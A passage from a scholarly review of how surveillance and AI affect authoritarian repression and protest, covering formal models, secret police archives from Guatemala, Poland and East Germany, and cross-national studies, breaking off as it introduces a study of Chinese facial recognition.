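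Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI may leave autocrats understanding their countries less well. They accept that machine learning looks attractive to a ruler, because it seems to show what people think of his policies without him having to ask them. But software trained on biased data can turn that bias into false conclusions presented with confidence. They think democracies have this problem too, but that leaders in autocracies are likely to miss much of the bias and may find their own ideology confirmed.

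For example, suppose a ministry trains a model on messages from frightened dockers, and the model rates them as satisfied. The ministry cuts their wages. Few dare to complain, so the next round of training data looks even better. Officials chosen for loyalty can make this worse. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model in which repression raises what a dictator stands to lose from being overthrown, so he puts more weight on loyalty than on competence when choosing subordinates, which makes bad decisions more likely. These subordinates would probably also choose the software's data and report its results.

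Dragu and Lupu (2020) give the best reply in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. They argue that a government can escape the dilemma with technology that lets people express some discontent but stops them from organising. Landline telephones did not allow this because listening to everyone's calls cost too much, and neither did state television, which gave people no way to express dissent. The internet may allow it because governments can search and filter it cheaply. They cite research suggesting that the Chinese government lets people criticise some of its policies online, which helps it to gauge support, but censors posts that might lead to collective action.

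The reply is strongest for organised groups, because a government can badly misjudge its own popularity and still find a small group that meets regularly. The argument about delusion applies better to disastrous policies and unplanned revolts. Even in those cases, what rulers know with AI should be compared with what they knew before it, and Ceaușescu's officials, for example, kept him poorly informed.

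### Why better technology can increase repression

Dragu and Lupu's argument rests on a game in which digital technology helps both sides. A government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much to put into mobilising people. They choose at the same time, since neither can fully observe the other. The government's effort, *r*, determines the probability *S* that it stops the group before it can mobilise. If that fails, the group's effort, *p*, determines the probability *G* that it brings the government down. The overall chance that the government falls is

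*(1 − S) × G*

Power is worth 1 to whoever ends up with it, and effort reduces each side's payoff. With better technology, represented by a higher value of *t*, the same effort reduces both sides' payoffs by less.

The government represses more when it expects a vigorous opposition, and the opposition does less when it expects heavy repression, because its work will probably fail. The game has one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own.

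Better technology makes both repression and organising easier. The government represses more, both because repression is easier and because it expects easier organising to embolden its opponents. For the opposition, organising is easier but also more likely to fail, so its effort may rise or fall.

Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with simple formulas. They set *S* = *r* and *G* = *p*, with costs of *r*²/(2*t*) for the government and *p*²/(2*t*) for the opposition. The government then does best with *r* = *tp*, and the opposition with *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving these gives *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²). The table gives the results for five levels of technology.

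| Technology (*t*) | Group stopped early | Group wins if not stopped | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

Improvements in technology at first make the government more likely to fall, but beyond about *t* = 0.58 they make it safer. Dragu and Lupu attribute this reversal to the opposition starting to reduce its effort. In their formulas, however, the opposition's effort keeps rising until *t* = 1, so between 0.58 and 1 the government becomes safer only because repression grows faster than that effort.

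The table also illustrates Dragu and Lupu's warning about studying only the groups that reach the streets. Such groups win 24% of the time both at *t* = 0.25 and at *t* = 4, so a researcher who counted only them would conclude that technology had made no difference. But the chance that the government falls drops from 22% to 1%, because at *t* = 4 the government stops nearly all groups before they reach the streets. A decline in shootings of protesters could have the same cause, as Dragu and Lupu point out, and need not mean that the government has become more humane.

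Repression rises even if technology helps only the opposition, because the government anticipates more activity. The government is worse off in that case, so Dragu and Lupu expect it to block such technology if it can.

These forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that enough effort can stop any group. Suppose instead that evasion works so well that even the maximum effort of 1 stops only half of all groups, so *S* = *r*/2. If the cost formulas stay the same and the opposition's effort also has a maximum of 1, the chance that the government falls levels off at 50% once *t* reaches 2, instead of shrinking towards zero. We cannot tell from the game which version is closer to reality. The game also includes no innocent people who could be arrested by mistake, so the calibration dilemma never arises.

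Some rulers may also choose not to prevent every protest. In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2019) find that rulers who can fully repress political action create despotic regimes, while those with moderate capacity may allow open contestation. If AI gave a ruler with moderate capacity the means to repress fully, that ruler might no longer have a reason to tolerate opposition.

### The ruler's own security service

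Dragu and Lupu's game treats the government as a single player, but rulers depend on people whose interests may differ from their own. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models a ruler and the security agents who watch his opponents. It examines moral hazard, the risk that people hired to serve someone else use the position for themselves. Agents can engage in politics, using their influence to take some of the ruler's gains from power. They can also engage in corruption, which enriches them without reducing his gains.

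In the model, the ruler is more likely to stay in power if his agents can engage only in politics than if they can choose between politics and corruption, even though corruption might seem less dangerous to him. Both he and the agents are also better off. This may be because an agent who lives off the ruler's gains has a strong interest in keeping him in power, while one who profits from corruption has less reason to look for conspirators.

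Mass surveillance could give officers many opportunities to take bribes. If a system flags 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, any of them might pay an officer to be taken off the list, including the few real organisers. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, show that higher security spending can coincide with lower repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems grow. Budgets and staff numbers may therefore be poor measures of a state's capacity to repress.

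Automation would reduce the number of agents a ruler has to trust. But the few who remained would control the records on everyone, including his ministers and generals, and would be well placed to use those records against him.

### When opponents change tactics

In the models so far, the opposition has only one kind of activity and chooses how much of it to do. The political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed in 1987 that opponents choose between tactics by weighing what each achieves against its drawbacks. If a government represses one tactic, they use it less and another more. In his main example, repressing peaceful protest reduces it but increases violence. Total dissent may rise or fall, depending on how effective the tactics are.

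Applied to surveillance, this substitution hypothesis predicts that dockers who can no longer meet safely will switch to other tactics. They might talk at football matches, petition the port authority openly or work slowly without any agreement, and one of them might sabotage a crane. Evidence for the hypothesis would be a fall in the repressed tactic followed soon afterwards by a rise in another among the same people. A fall in every tactic would suggest deterrence, and a rise in every tactic would suggest backlash. But if opponents switch to something harder to see, the records will show a decline even though resistance continues in another form. Secret police files from Poland allow one such test because they record hidden activity as well as public protest.

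### Assumptions that divide the models

In Kuran's model, a revolt can begin with individuals who never planned anything, whereas in Dragu and Lupu's an opposition group must organise before it can act. A government that prevented all such organising would be safe in Dragu and Lupu's model but could still fall in Kuran's. The protection that surveillance gives a ruler therefore depends on how often serious challenges need hidden preparation.

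The models also differ on how surveillance affects people's willingness to act. In Dragu and Lupu's game, an opposition that expects more repression always does less. In Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance can create a climate of fear because citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more. But when citizens also have access to public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and can amplify dissent. In Xu's model of repression and co-optation, rulers can also buy opponents off.

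Finally, Dragu and Lupu assume that both sides know how much each level of effort costs and achieves. A real docker has to rely on rumours. If he overestimates the police, the government's reputation may deter him even if its software can't detect anyone. That deterrence could vanish quickly once a few people defied the police and went unpunished.

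## Secret police archives from Guatemala, Poland and East Germany

Secret police agencies recorded meetings, recruitment and other hidden activity as well as protests, so researchers can use their files to test some of these models. They have turned files from Guatemala, Poland and East Germany into datasets for comparing hundreds of municipalities or counties. The police in these countries relied mainly on informers, detectives and paper records, so the results concern surveillance before AI.

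### Cause and effect in police records

Governments send secret police where they expect trouble, which makes simple comparisons between towns misleading. If towns with more officers have more protests, the officers may have provoked the protests or been sent because of them. This can also hide a real effect. Suppose extra officers halve the number of protests in a town, but the government sends them only to towns that would otherwise have had twice as many protests as the rest. Every town then has the same number of protests, and the officers appear to have no effect.

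Assigning officers to towns by lottery would solve the problem, but governments do not deploy secret police that way. Researchers instead look for an instrumental variable, something that changes the amount of surveillance or repression in a place for reasons unrelated to how rebellious the place is. Suppose a clerical error sends extra officers to some ports. On average, these ports have two more officers than the others and 0.4 fewer strikes a year. If the ports are otherwise alike, each extra officer prevents an average of 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 strikes a year.

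This calculation depends on three assumptions. The error must have changed the number of officers, which the data can confirm. It must also have been unrelated to other causes of strikes, and it must have affected strikes only by changing the number of officers, not, for example, by costing so much that the government cut dockers' wages. Data can only partly confirm the last two assumptions, so researchers have to argue for them from history. Even if all three hold, the estimate applies only to places where the error changed the number of officers.

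### Guatemala: breaking up meetings and breaking up marches

After Guatemala's 36-year civil war, a truth commission asked the defence and interior ministries for records and received almost nothing. Officials said they did not document their daily business, according to Doyle (2007), an analyst at the National Security Archive, an American research group. But in 2005, more than 10 million pages of National Police records turned up in an abandoned building in Guatemala City (Willard, 2021). The officers who wrote them had not expected outsiders to read them.

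*Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (Sullivan, 2016) used these records to study 1975 to 1985. A pilot study showed that more than 95% of the politically relevant documents were in the files of two offices, the police chief's and one that coordinated police and military activity. Researchers then read every document from those offices, more than 300,000 in total, and noted the type, month and municipality of each political event.

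Sullivan separated mobilisation from overt collective challenges. Mobilisation largely matches clandestine organising. It includes clandestine meetings, combat training, buying arms and planning attacks, but also press conferences and graffiti. Overt challenges include marches, strikes, kidnappings and armed attacks, the last two because guerrillas were fighting the government at the time.

Sullivan found that dissent declined significantly when the police repressed activities such as holding meetings, training participants and raising funds, but that repressing overt challenges produced a backlash. The table gives estimates from his instrumental variable analysis, for the whole country and for municipalities with literacy above and below 50%. He uses literacy as an indicator of how strong the state was locally.

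| Municipalities | Later overt challenges per act of mobilisation repressed | Later overt challenges per overt challenge repressed |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 0.7 fewer | about 4 more |
| Higher literacy | about 0.4 fewer | no clear effect |
| Lower literacy | no clear effect | about 3 to 7 more |

The size of these effects is uncertain. The estimated nationwide backlash was 17 additional challenges without control variables and four with them. Sullivan summarises the effect of repressing mobilisation as roughly one fewer challenge for every two activities repressed.

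His instrument is the share of abuses in a municipality that human rights groups had reported in the previous six months. Such reports threatened American aid, which gave the government a reason to change its methods. A former army officer told the researcher Jennifer Schirmer that the government should pay squatters off instead of killing them, because of international press coverage and "the loans". Twelve squatter leaders later disappeared, and their tortured bodies turned up in the city dump.

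Sullivan acknowledges several weaknesses in this instrument. Reporting was associated with more repression after some intervals and less after others, so it is hard to tell how reporting influenced the police. The instrument cannot separate the repression of meetings from the repression of marches, because the human rights data rarely identify the target well enough. Human rights groups may also have struggled to work in the most violent areas. However, ordinary comparisons across municipalities and months, made without the instrument, showed effects in the same directions.

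The contrast between stronger and weaker local states is less well supported. When Sullivan divided municipalities by their distance from police and military bases instead of by literacy, both effects appeared in both groups. Literacy was low in the indigenous highlands, where the state had little presence before this period, so the literacy measure may partly reflect differences in language or in how the war was fought.

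Backlash also seems to have depended on organisation. In municipalities where the files recorded no mobilisation during the previous six months, repressing overt challenges had no clear effect on later ones. Angry people may need organisers to act together again. But some of these municipalities may have had organisers the police had not noticed.

These findings fit Dragu and Lupu's assumption that opposition groups must organise before they can act, but do not isolate the effect of surveillance, because repression in Guatemala included disappearances and murder. A government that found the six dockworkers meeting and warned them could not expect the same result as one that killed them.

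### Guatemala: an earthquake disrupts surveillance

On 4 February 1976 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck Guatemala and cut roads, telephone lines and electricity. Liu and Sullivan, in *And the Heat Goes On*, use the damage to study what happens when police can no longer watch a district. They argue that monitoring people lets police stop opposition early and with little violence, and that without it they must react harshly once opposition appears.

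A field report rated the original damage in each municipality from 0 to 100. Liu and Sullivan estimated the pace of repairs with a formula that assumes damage declines exponentially, and faster in places closer to the capital. They used location in the Motagua Fault zone as their instrument, because the fault's location has nothing to do with politics. They followed 324 municipalities month by month until a coup in March 1982.

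Damage one standard deviation above the median was associated with a tenfold increase in the predicted rate of police repression. (A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.) Even after such an increase, incidents can still be few, because the files record police repression in only about 3% of municipality-months. Repression declined as the infrastructure recovered.

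Liu and Sullivan infer the loss of surveillance from earthquake damage rather than measure it. The earthquake also changed local politics. Reconstruction brought new cooperatives, and displaced indigenous communities organised in languages that even local police did not understand. Some of the extra repression may therefore have been a response to more resistance rather than a result of poorer surveillance.

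The study tries to rule this out by controlling for the numbers of protests and organising activities. But these numbers come from the police files, and police who had lost track of organisers would also have recorded fewer of their meetings. The study gives stronger evidence that repression rose where the earthquake did most damage than that it rose because the police had lost track of organisers.

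If Liu and Sullivan's explanation is right, a fall in police violence can mean that surveillance has improved, as Dragu and Lupu warned.

### Poland: spy priests and Saturday work

*Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) counts the secret police officers in 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, a region of southern Poland. Only 49 of these had an officer at any time between 1945 and 1989. Officers recruited and supervised informers, so their number serves as a measure of the whole local network.

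Hager and Krakowski measured protest using 276 strikes between 1980 and 1986 by Solidarność, the independent trade union that grew into a national opposition movement. They measured sabotage using people's refusal to do unpaid Saturday work between 1975 and 1979. The state called this work voluntary but in practice required it, and many people signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Officials recorded the value of the work in each municipality, and Hager and Krakowski treated a low value per resident as a sign of sabotage. This measure is indirect because the work might also have been worth less in places with poorer tools or less industry.

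Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 less sabotage. When Hager and Krakowski compared each municipality with itself over time, the figure for protest rose to 0.16. They could not do the same for sabotage because only two municipalities would have remained in the sample.

These figures could still reflect officers being sent to rebellious towns, so Hager and Krakowski used "spy priests" as an instrumental variable. From 1946 the secret police tried to recruit Catholic priests as agents. Some volunteered, but the police blackmailed others or approached men who drank heavily or had quarrelled with their bishops. The priests passed on what they heard in confession, which the police used to force parishioners to inform as well. Around Katowice, the network grew from two informers to 14 in the first two months of 1952.

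The Church assigned priests to towns, usually to fill a vacancy, and had appointed most of them before the police began recruiting priests as spies. It opposed the government and removed priests it discovered spying. Whether a town had a priest the police could recruit was therefore arguably a matter of luck. Towns with such priests later had more secret police officers.

The police could still have tried harder to recruit priests in rebellious towns. Hager and Krakowski found that protests and sabotage in the 1940s did not predict which towns had spy priests, and neither did the make-up of the population in an 1871 census. The instrument is also valid only if a spy priest in the 1950s had no other influence on strikes thirty years later, for example by turning his parish against the government.

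The original results of *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* appeared to confirm that surveillance increased protest, but Hager and Krakowski (2024) published a correction that weakens this conclusion. Their method first uses spy priests to predict the number of officers in each municipality, then uses the predicted number to explain protest or sabotage. Controls for factors such as wealth and population belong in both stages, but the original analysis included them only in the first. The table shows the effect of one more officer, in standard deviations.

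| Analysis | Protest | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison without the instrument | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Spy priests, controls in the first stage only | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Spy priests, controls in both stages | +0.04, not significant | −0.17 |

The corrected protest estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to +0.14, so it is compatible with both no effect and the 0.09 from the simpler comparison. The sabotage result holds after this correction and is somewhat larger. Neither result is significant in another check, which uses only priests on whom the police had compromising information. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected analyses have few observations and so could easily miss a real effect.

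The substitution hypothesis predicts that people prevented from protesting will turn to less visible resistance, such as sabotage. In Poland, sabotage was lower where there were more officers, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts if surveillance suppressed protest. But the correction leaves it unclear whether surveillance affected protest at all, so the Polish data are a weak test of the hypothesis.

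Hager and Krakowski attribute the fall in sabotage to the discipline of protesters, who did not want to give the police an excuse to attack them. Union leaders kept drunk members away from strikes and checked that people turned up for Saturday work. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the sabotage data end in 1979, the year before Solidarność was founded. Hager and Krakowski reply that places with protests in the 1970s also tended to have them in the 1980s.

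A simpler explanation is that people did their Saturday work because an informer might have been watching. Hager and Krakowski doubt this, partly because the dissidents they interviewed did not give fear as a reason, and partly because sabotage was also lower where officers had no instructions to monitor it. But workers may not have known what instructions the officers had, and people who became dissidents were probably less fearful than most.

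The same caution applies to their evidence that surveillance made people angry. In 62 testimonies by dissidents, anger was the emotion most closely associated with words about surveillance. But people frightened into silence by surveillance would be unlikely to leave such a testimony. Anger may explain why some people joined the opposition, but the testimonies don't show that surveillance increased the total number who did.

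### East Germany: fewer prisoners, more covert harassment

Steinert's *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (2023) examines what secret police do with better information. It distinguishes two kinds of autocracy. A power-maximising regime tolerates no opposition and would rather punish innocent people than miss an opponent. A cost-minimising regime wants to stay in power using as few resources as possible, so it leaves doubtful cases alone.

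Suppose the police in the dockworkers' city have 100 suspects, including the six organisers, but firm evidence against only one man. A power-maximising regime imprisons all 100, and a cost-minimising regime imprisons one. If surveillance then identifies the organisers perfectly, both regimes imprison six, so better information reduces the number of prisoners under the power-maximising regime and increases it under the cost-minimising one.

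Steinert regards East Germany as power-maximising and therefore expected counties with better surveillance to have fewer political prisoners. He compared the number of informers in each county at the end of each year with the number of people imprisoned for political offences the following year, up to 1988. He measured informers per resident and per person under an "operative identity check", the Stasi's procedure for people it suspected but had not yet classified as opponents.

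On both measures, more informers were associated with fewer political prisoners. Moving from a low to a high level of informers reduced the expected number of political imprisonments by about five. The result held when Steinert controlled for wiretaps and bugged flats, allowed for missing data and excluded an outlier.

He also expected well-informed police to rely more on covert harassment, which requires inside knowledge and attracts less public anger. The Stasi called these operations "decomposition". Its agents sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, ruined careers, and entered flats to move or remove objects so that the occupants felt they were losing control. Informers spread rumours about fellow members of dissident groups.

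Harassment was more common in counties with more informers per resident. It was also more common in counties with more informers per monitored person, but that relationship disappeared when Steinert used statistical estimates to fill in missing data. Neither relationship was statistically significant in models that allowed for persistent differences between counties. The evidence for a fall in imprisonment is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a rise in harassment.

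Steinert's explanation of that fall is harder to confirm, because he does not observe whether prisoners were real opponents. He argues that the Stasi imprisoned fewer innocent people, but people in closely watched counties might instead have dared to do less. He thinks this is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since most people did not know how many informers were around them. One former political prisoner told him that people knew who the informers were only in exceptional cases.

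The measure of informers per suspect has another weakness. A county with few suspects automatically has more informers for each of them, and may also have few prisoners simply because it has little opposition. Steinert controls for the number of people the Stasi had classified as opponents, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Measuring informers per resident avoids the problem and gives the same result for imprisonment.

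As a further check, Steinert used the strength of West German television signals as an instrument, because the Stasi adjusted its informer network according to where it expected Western broadcasts to encourage opposition. Television could also have changed viewers' opinions in ways the Stasi's lists of suspects did not capture, so he treats this analysis as only suggestive.

If Steinert is right, better surveillance eases the calibration dilemma for a ruler who would otherwise arrest everyone whose loyalty is in doubt. He can arrest fewer people by mistake, and so provoke less anger, without letting more opponents escape.

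Surveillance can also hinder organising without arrests. According to Hager and Krakowski, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found that spying in East Germany reduced people's trust in other citizens. The six dockers would find it harder to recruit a seventh if each thought that any colleague might be an informer, even if none was. Hager and Krakowski argue that in Poland the same distrust sometimes pushed people to oppose the government openly to clear themselves of suspicion. Kazimierz Świtoń, for example, joined a Catholic society in Katowice that turned out to include a prominent opposition group. Its members took him for an agent and accepted him only after he had joined a public hunger strike.

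### Did secrecy attract the police?

None of these studies directly tests whether hiding drew police attention. Sullivan's list of nearly a hundred event types includes clandestine meetings and possession of illegal literature, but it has no category for precautions such as using a false name or losing a police tail. A clandestine meeting could appear in his data only if the police had learned of it, and the data do not show whether they learned of it because the participants behaved secretively or because somebody betrayed it.

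The triggers the studies do describe have more to do with people's aims and opinions. Sullivan (2016), in *Undermining Resistance*, found that the Guatemalan police anticipated open challenges by identifying the organising activities that groups relied on. The police aimed early repression specifically at groups with radical demands. The Stasi upgraded an identity check to a full operation when it found concrete evidence of what it called "negative-hostile" attitudes.

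In Poland, some people had used false names to avoid prosecution by the communist authorities. When they admitted this in confession, a priest who spied for the police could report it, and the police then used it to blackmail them into becoming informers. The false names seem to have worked until their users told someone, and there is no sign that the names themselves had aroused suspicion.

The closest test of evasion is Sullivan and Davenport's *Resistance is mobile* (2018), a study of the Republic of New Africa, a black nationalist organisation in the United States, and the police "Red Squads" that acted against it between 1968 and 1971. After overt repression, the organisation adopted tactics and structures that were harder to observe. Covert surveillance then failed to identify its members or what they were doing.

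This result contradicts the claim that hiding always exposes the people who hide. Sullivan and Davenport used material from the organisation as well as from the police, so they could look for activity that police files alone would not show. But the result concerns one organisation, and the police had no phone location records or face matching. A change of tactics that defeated a Red Squad might leave obvious traces today.

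Some Polish students instead stopped hiding. Jan Jurkiewicz, an opposition activist in Katowice, recalled that his student association believed the police would find it difficult to conspire against people whose names were on public notice boards. Informers had less to reveal as a result, and in reports from the time the secret police acknowledged that informers at the university had become less important and were submitting fewer denunciations.

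Such openness helped only because the government was unwilling to imprison everyone on the list. In Guatemala, where the police and army killed people they considered subversive, a public list of names could have been fatal. Openness also gives up surprise, which the dockers need if their employer could use advance notice of the strike to hire replacements.

### Organisers and regimes missing from the files

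Police files can make surveillance look more effective than it was because they leave out organisers the police never noticed. Suppose 100 committees plan strikes, and the police discover 30 and break them all up. Of the 70 they miss, 20 strike and 50 give up for other reasons. The files would show that every committee known to the police had failed.

If the 30 discovered committees were otherwise like the rest, about nine would have gone on strike without police action, so the police prevented about nine of a possible 29 strikes. But the discovered committees may have been unusually large or careless, in which case success against them would be weak evidence of the police's chances against a committee that took precautions.

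This bias affects some findings more than others. A decline in recorded meetings might only mean that organisers had become better at hiding. Sullivan's main outcome is overt challenges, which are much harder for police to overlook, so the decline he found is more credible. But his estimate describes the effect of repressing activities the police had already found, and it cannot show what share of all activities those were.

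Officers' interests also affected what they wrote down. Sullivan notes that the Guatemalan police might have exaggerated a movement to obtain a larger budget, or played it down to appear successful. The police also had reasons to hide atrocities. Few massacres appear in their data, partly because the police did not carry them out. Only a handful of military records have leaked, according to Willard, so the worst violence of the war is largely missing from these datasets.

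The number of registered informers may reflect officers' career incentives more than the extent of surveillance. In 1975 Poland replaced its 17 provinces with 49 smaller ones, which created many new senior posts in the secret police. In *The bureaucratic politics of authoritarian repression*, Thomson (2023) found that areas that gained more police headquarters then registered informers significantly faster. He attributes this to officers competing for promotion. The effect was about as large as that of a nationwide wave of unrest in June 1976.

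Thomson treats the extra informers as an increase in the agency's capacity, but an officer who wanted to impress his superiors could also have registered people who had little to report. The same finding slightly strengthens the case for comparing places by their police numbers, because it suggests that those numbers depended partly on administrative boundaries and ambition, not only on how rebellious each place was.

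Researchers can read these files because the agencies that produced them no longer exist. The communist governments of Poland and East Germany lost power in 1989, and Guatemala disbanded its National Police as part of the peace accords. Secret police who still protect a ruler seldom open their archives. The available evidence may therefore come disproportionately from regimes that surveillance failed to save, which would make surveillance look less effective than it can be. The files also omit organisers the police never discovered, which biases the evidence in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

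East Germany's collapse also shows the limits of detailed knowledge of individuals. The Stasi's dense network of informers did not save the government, which fell within a year of the last data in Steinert's study. Even with a file on each known dissident, the Stasi could not know how many other people would join a protest once it looked safe. This number is hidden in Kuran's model of revolutions.

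### Informers compared with sensors

An informer can learn what people intend. Polish spy priests visited parishioners at home, heard their confessions and monitored underground student groups. An informer in the dockers' flat could report their planned strike date, and that the youngest docker would probably talk if the police frightened him. A microphone might capture some of this, but the police would first need a reason to put one there.

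Informers can also act on what they learn. The Stasi used them to start rumours, isolate members and prevent groups from organising. Unlike a camera, an informer can persuade a committee to postpone a meeting or convince its members that their treasurer is stealing.

The Stasi used both informers and electronic surveillance, so the two can be compared. When Steinert controlled for the number of tapped calls and bugged flats, the relationship between informers and imprisonment remained, which suggests that informers contributed something that the electronic equipment of the time did not. The comparison is rough because his informer data were broken down by county, but his electronic data only by East Germany's 15 districts.

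Sensors have the advantage where informers are unreliable or absent. *'It's Not Gossip, It's True'* (Janssens, 2020) examines letters and reports in which Guatemalans denounced neighbours, former friends and fellow villagers. Their motives included personal grievances, opportunism and the hope of surviving the war. Such motives do not distort phone mast records, although an analyst can misread them. The masts also register people whom nobody thought to watch, whereas an informer can report only what he noticed and remembers about groups that have admitted him.

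Organisers can defend themselves against informers by admitting only people they have known for years or by demanding proof of loyalty that involves hardship, such as Świtoń's hunger strike. These tests don't protect against location records, because a member whom everybody rightly trusts still exposes the group if he carries his phone to every meeting.

Informers and phone records are most useful to the police when combined. Even a doubtful tip from an informer can give them a first suspect, whose phone records then show whom he meets. The records can also expose a false tip, for example by showing that the accused man was at work at the time of the supposed meeting.

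Informers may provoke more resistance than digital surveillance does. Hager and Krakowski suggest that surveillance in Poland caused anger because it was visible, extensive and continuous. They suggest that digital surveillance might cause less because people seldom notice it, can avoid it by staying offline, and are not made to suspect their friends. Hager and Krakowski call these ideas speculative, and the correction to their results makes it less certain that even the Polish system increased protest.

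Their point about staying offline also applies better to internet monitoring than to surveillance of a whole city, where a docker who never goes online still walks past street cameras.

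## Statistical studies of protest across countries and Chinese prefectures

Most secret police archives come from fallen governments. Protest records exist for almost every country, including those whose secret police still operate, and for hundreds of Chinese cities that have bought facial recognition software. Researchers can use these records to compare places with more and less surveillance, or one place before and after its police acquired new tools, but they usually cannot see how the police used them.

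### Secret police in 111 countries

*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) presents the first worldwide list of secret police organisations in non-democratic countries. An agency qualified if it targeted political opponents, answered directly to the ruler, kept its members and operations secret, specialised in domestic political intelligence and used violent methods such as torture. A country scores one for each year in which it had such an agency and zero otherwise, so the score is the same for a small agency as for one with half a million informers.

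Protest is harder to score, because existing datasets cover different countries, years and kinds of event. Choulis and colleagues used a scale that combines eight of these datasets through item-response theory, a method also used to mark exams. In an exam, the method estimates a pupil's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, giving hard and easy questions different weight. For protest, the datasets take the place of the questions, and the model estimates the underlying, or latent, level of protest that best explains the data for a country in a given year. This estimate cannot be converted into a number of protests.

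Choulis and colleagues then used fixed effects to separate the effect of secret police from other influences on protest. Fixed effects remove any influence that stays constant within a country, such as its geography, or that affects all countries in the same year, such as the end of the Cold War. Suppose a country creates a secret police force in 1975 and its protest score then falls from 1.0 to 0.5, while scores elsewhere fall by 0.2. The method attributes the remaining fall of 0.3 to the secret police. The estimate depends on countries that created or abolished such a force, because a country that always had one provides no before-and-after comparison.

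Across 3,251 country-years between 1962 and 2010, Choulis and colleagues found that protest was 0.27 lower on the scale when a secret police force existed. This difference is larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994. The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for population, wealth, economic growth, civil conflict, coup attempts and protest in neighbouring countries.

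The estimate became less precise when the paper compared years within a single regime's rule instead of within a country. The paper suggests that new regimes often abolish the secret police they inherit. If so, part of the original estimate comes from comparing an old dictatorship with its successor, which probably differed in many other ways. The estimate could also be biased in the opposite direction if rulers create secret police because they expect trouble.

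Choulis and colleagues think secret police reduce protest by gathering intelligence, which makes opponents less able to organise, and by spreading fear, which makes them less willing. Their data cannot separate these two effects. Fear might also explain why the national effect looks clearer than the corrected Polish result. People in a Polish town without officers still lived in a country with secret police, so a comparison between towns would miss any fear common to all of them.

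### Digital repression and the survival of dictators

The list of secret police ends in 2010, before most governments had much automated surveillance. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) examines dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. Its index of digital repression combines country experts' six ratings of how far a government censors, monitors or shuts down social media, filters or shuts down the internet, and replaces foreign social media with services it controls.

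Only one of the index's six ratings concerns surveillance. Governments that monitor their citizens online usually block websites too, and all six ratings are so closely correlated that the index cannot show which of them matters.

Frantz and colleagues compared each dictatorship with itself over time, testing whether the previous year's digital repression index explained the current year's protests. They used the previous year's index because experts rate a year knowing how it ended, which could influence their ratings. For example, their ratings of digital repression in Tunisia fell sharply for 2011, the year protesters overthrew President Ben Ali. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, reduced the chance of at least one protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%.

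Cambodia illustrates both the pattern and the difficulty of interpreting it. Thousands of people protested after a fraudulent election in July 2013. The government responded with force, temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to flag online criticism. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one by 2017. The monitoring may have contributed to this decline, but the government also used force and restricted internet access, so the sequence of events cannot show how much.

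Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings increased when digital repression did, although digital tools might be expected to reduce a government's need for violence. They argue that better information helps governments target violence, and cite reports that the Egyptian government put software on dissidents' phones to read their emails and follow their movements, then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. They found no sign that the violence came first, but a frightened ruler might increase both kinds of repression at about the same time, without either causing the other.

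Frantz and colleagues also suggest that people who take the trouble to get round China's internet filters to reach forbidden information may reveal themselves as dissenters. They do not test this mechanism.

Of the researchers discussed here, only Frantz and colleagues examined whether digital repression keeps rulers in power. Protest has become more relevant to that question because it brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, up from 16% between 1946 and 2000. Over the same periods, the share that fell to coups dropped from about a third to 9%.

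Across dictatorships, a one-unit higher score on the index was associated with an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. This result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When each regime was compared with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. The sample contains only 41 collapses, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, evidence that a government faces fewer protests should not be taken as evidence that it will last longer.

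### Internet access and killing in Syria

Protest counts are weak evidence of whether a government knows whom to target. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) examined this more directly by comparing internet access with how the Syrian government killed people during the civil war. Internet access helps opponents organise, but it also lets the government read their messages. Cutting the connection disrupts both the organising and the surveillance.

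Gohdes found that state violence was more targeted where the government provided internet access, particularly in areas it did not fully control, and that untargeted violence increased where the government restricted access. In slides from an early version of the research, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings were targeted in provinces with full access.

Targeted killings reflect what a government knows more directly than a count of marches would, because killing a chosen person requires information about that person. However, Gohdes infers surveillance from internet access. The army might have cut the internet in places it was about to shell, in which case the violence there would have been indiscriminate regardless of which communications the government could read.

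A targeted killing also does not show that surveillance detected someone new. The government might have learned a local organiser's name from an intercepted message, which would be detection, or it might have known the name for months and needed only an address. The killing would count as targeted in either case.

### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The most detailed study of AI and unrest, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines facial recognition in China. It compares prefectures, the level of government between provinces and counties, in three-month periods. It tests whether unrest leads local police to buy the software, whether the software then reduces unrest, and whether these purchases help the companies that make it.

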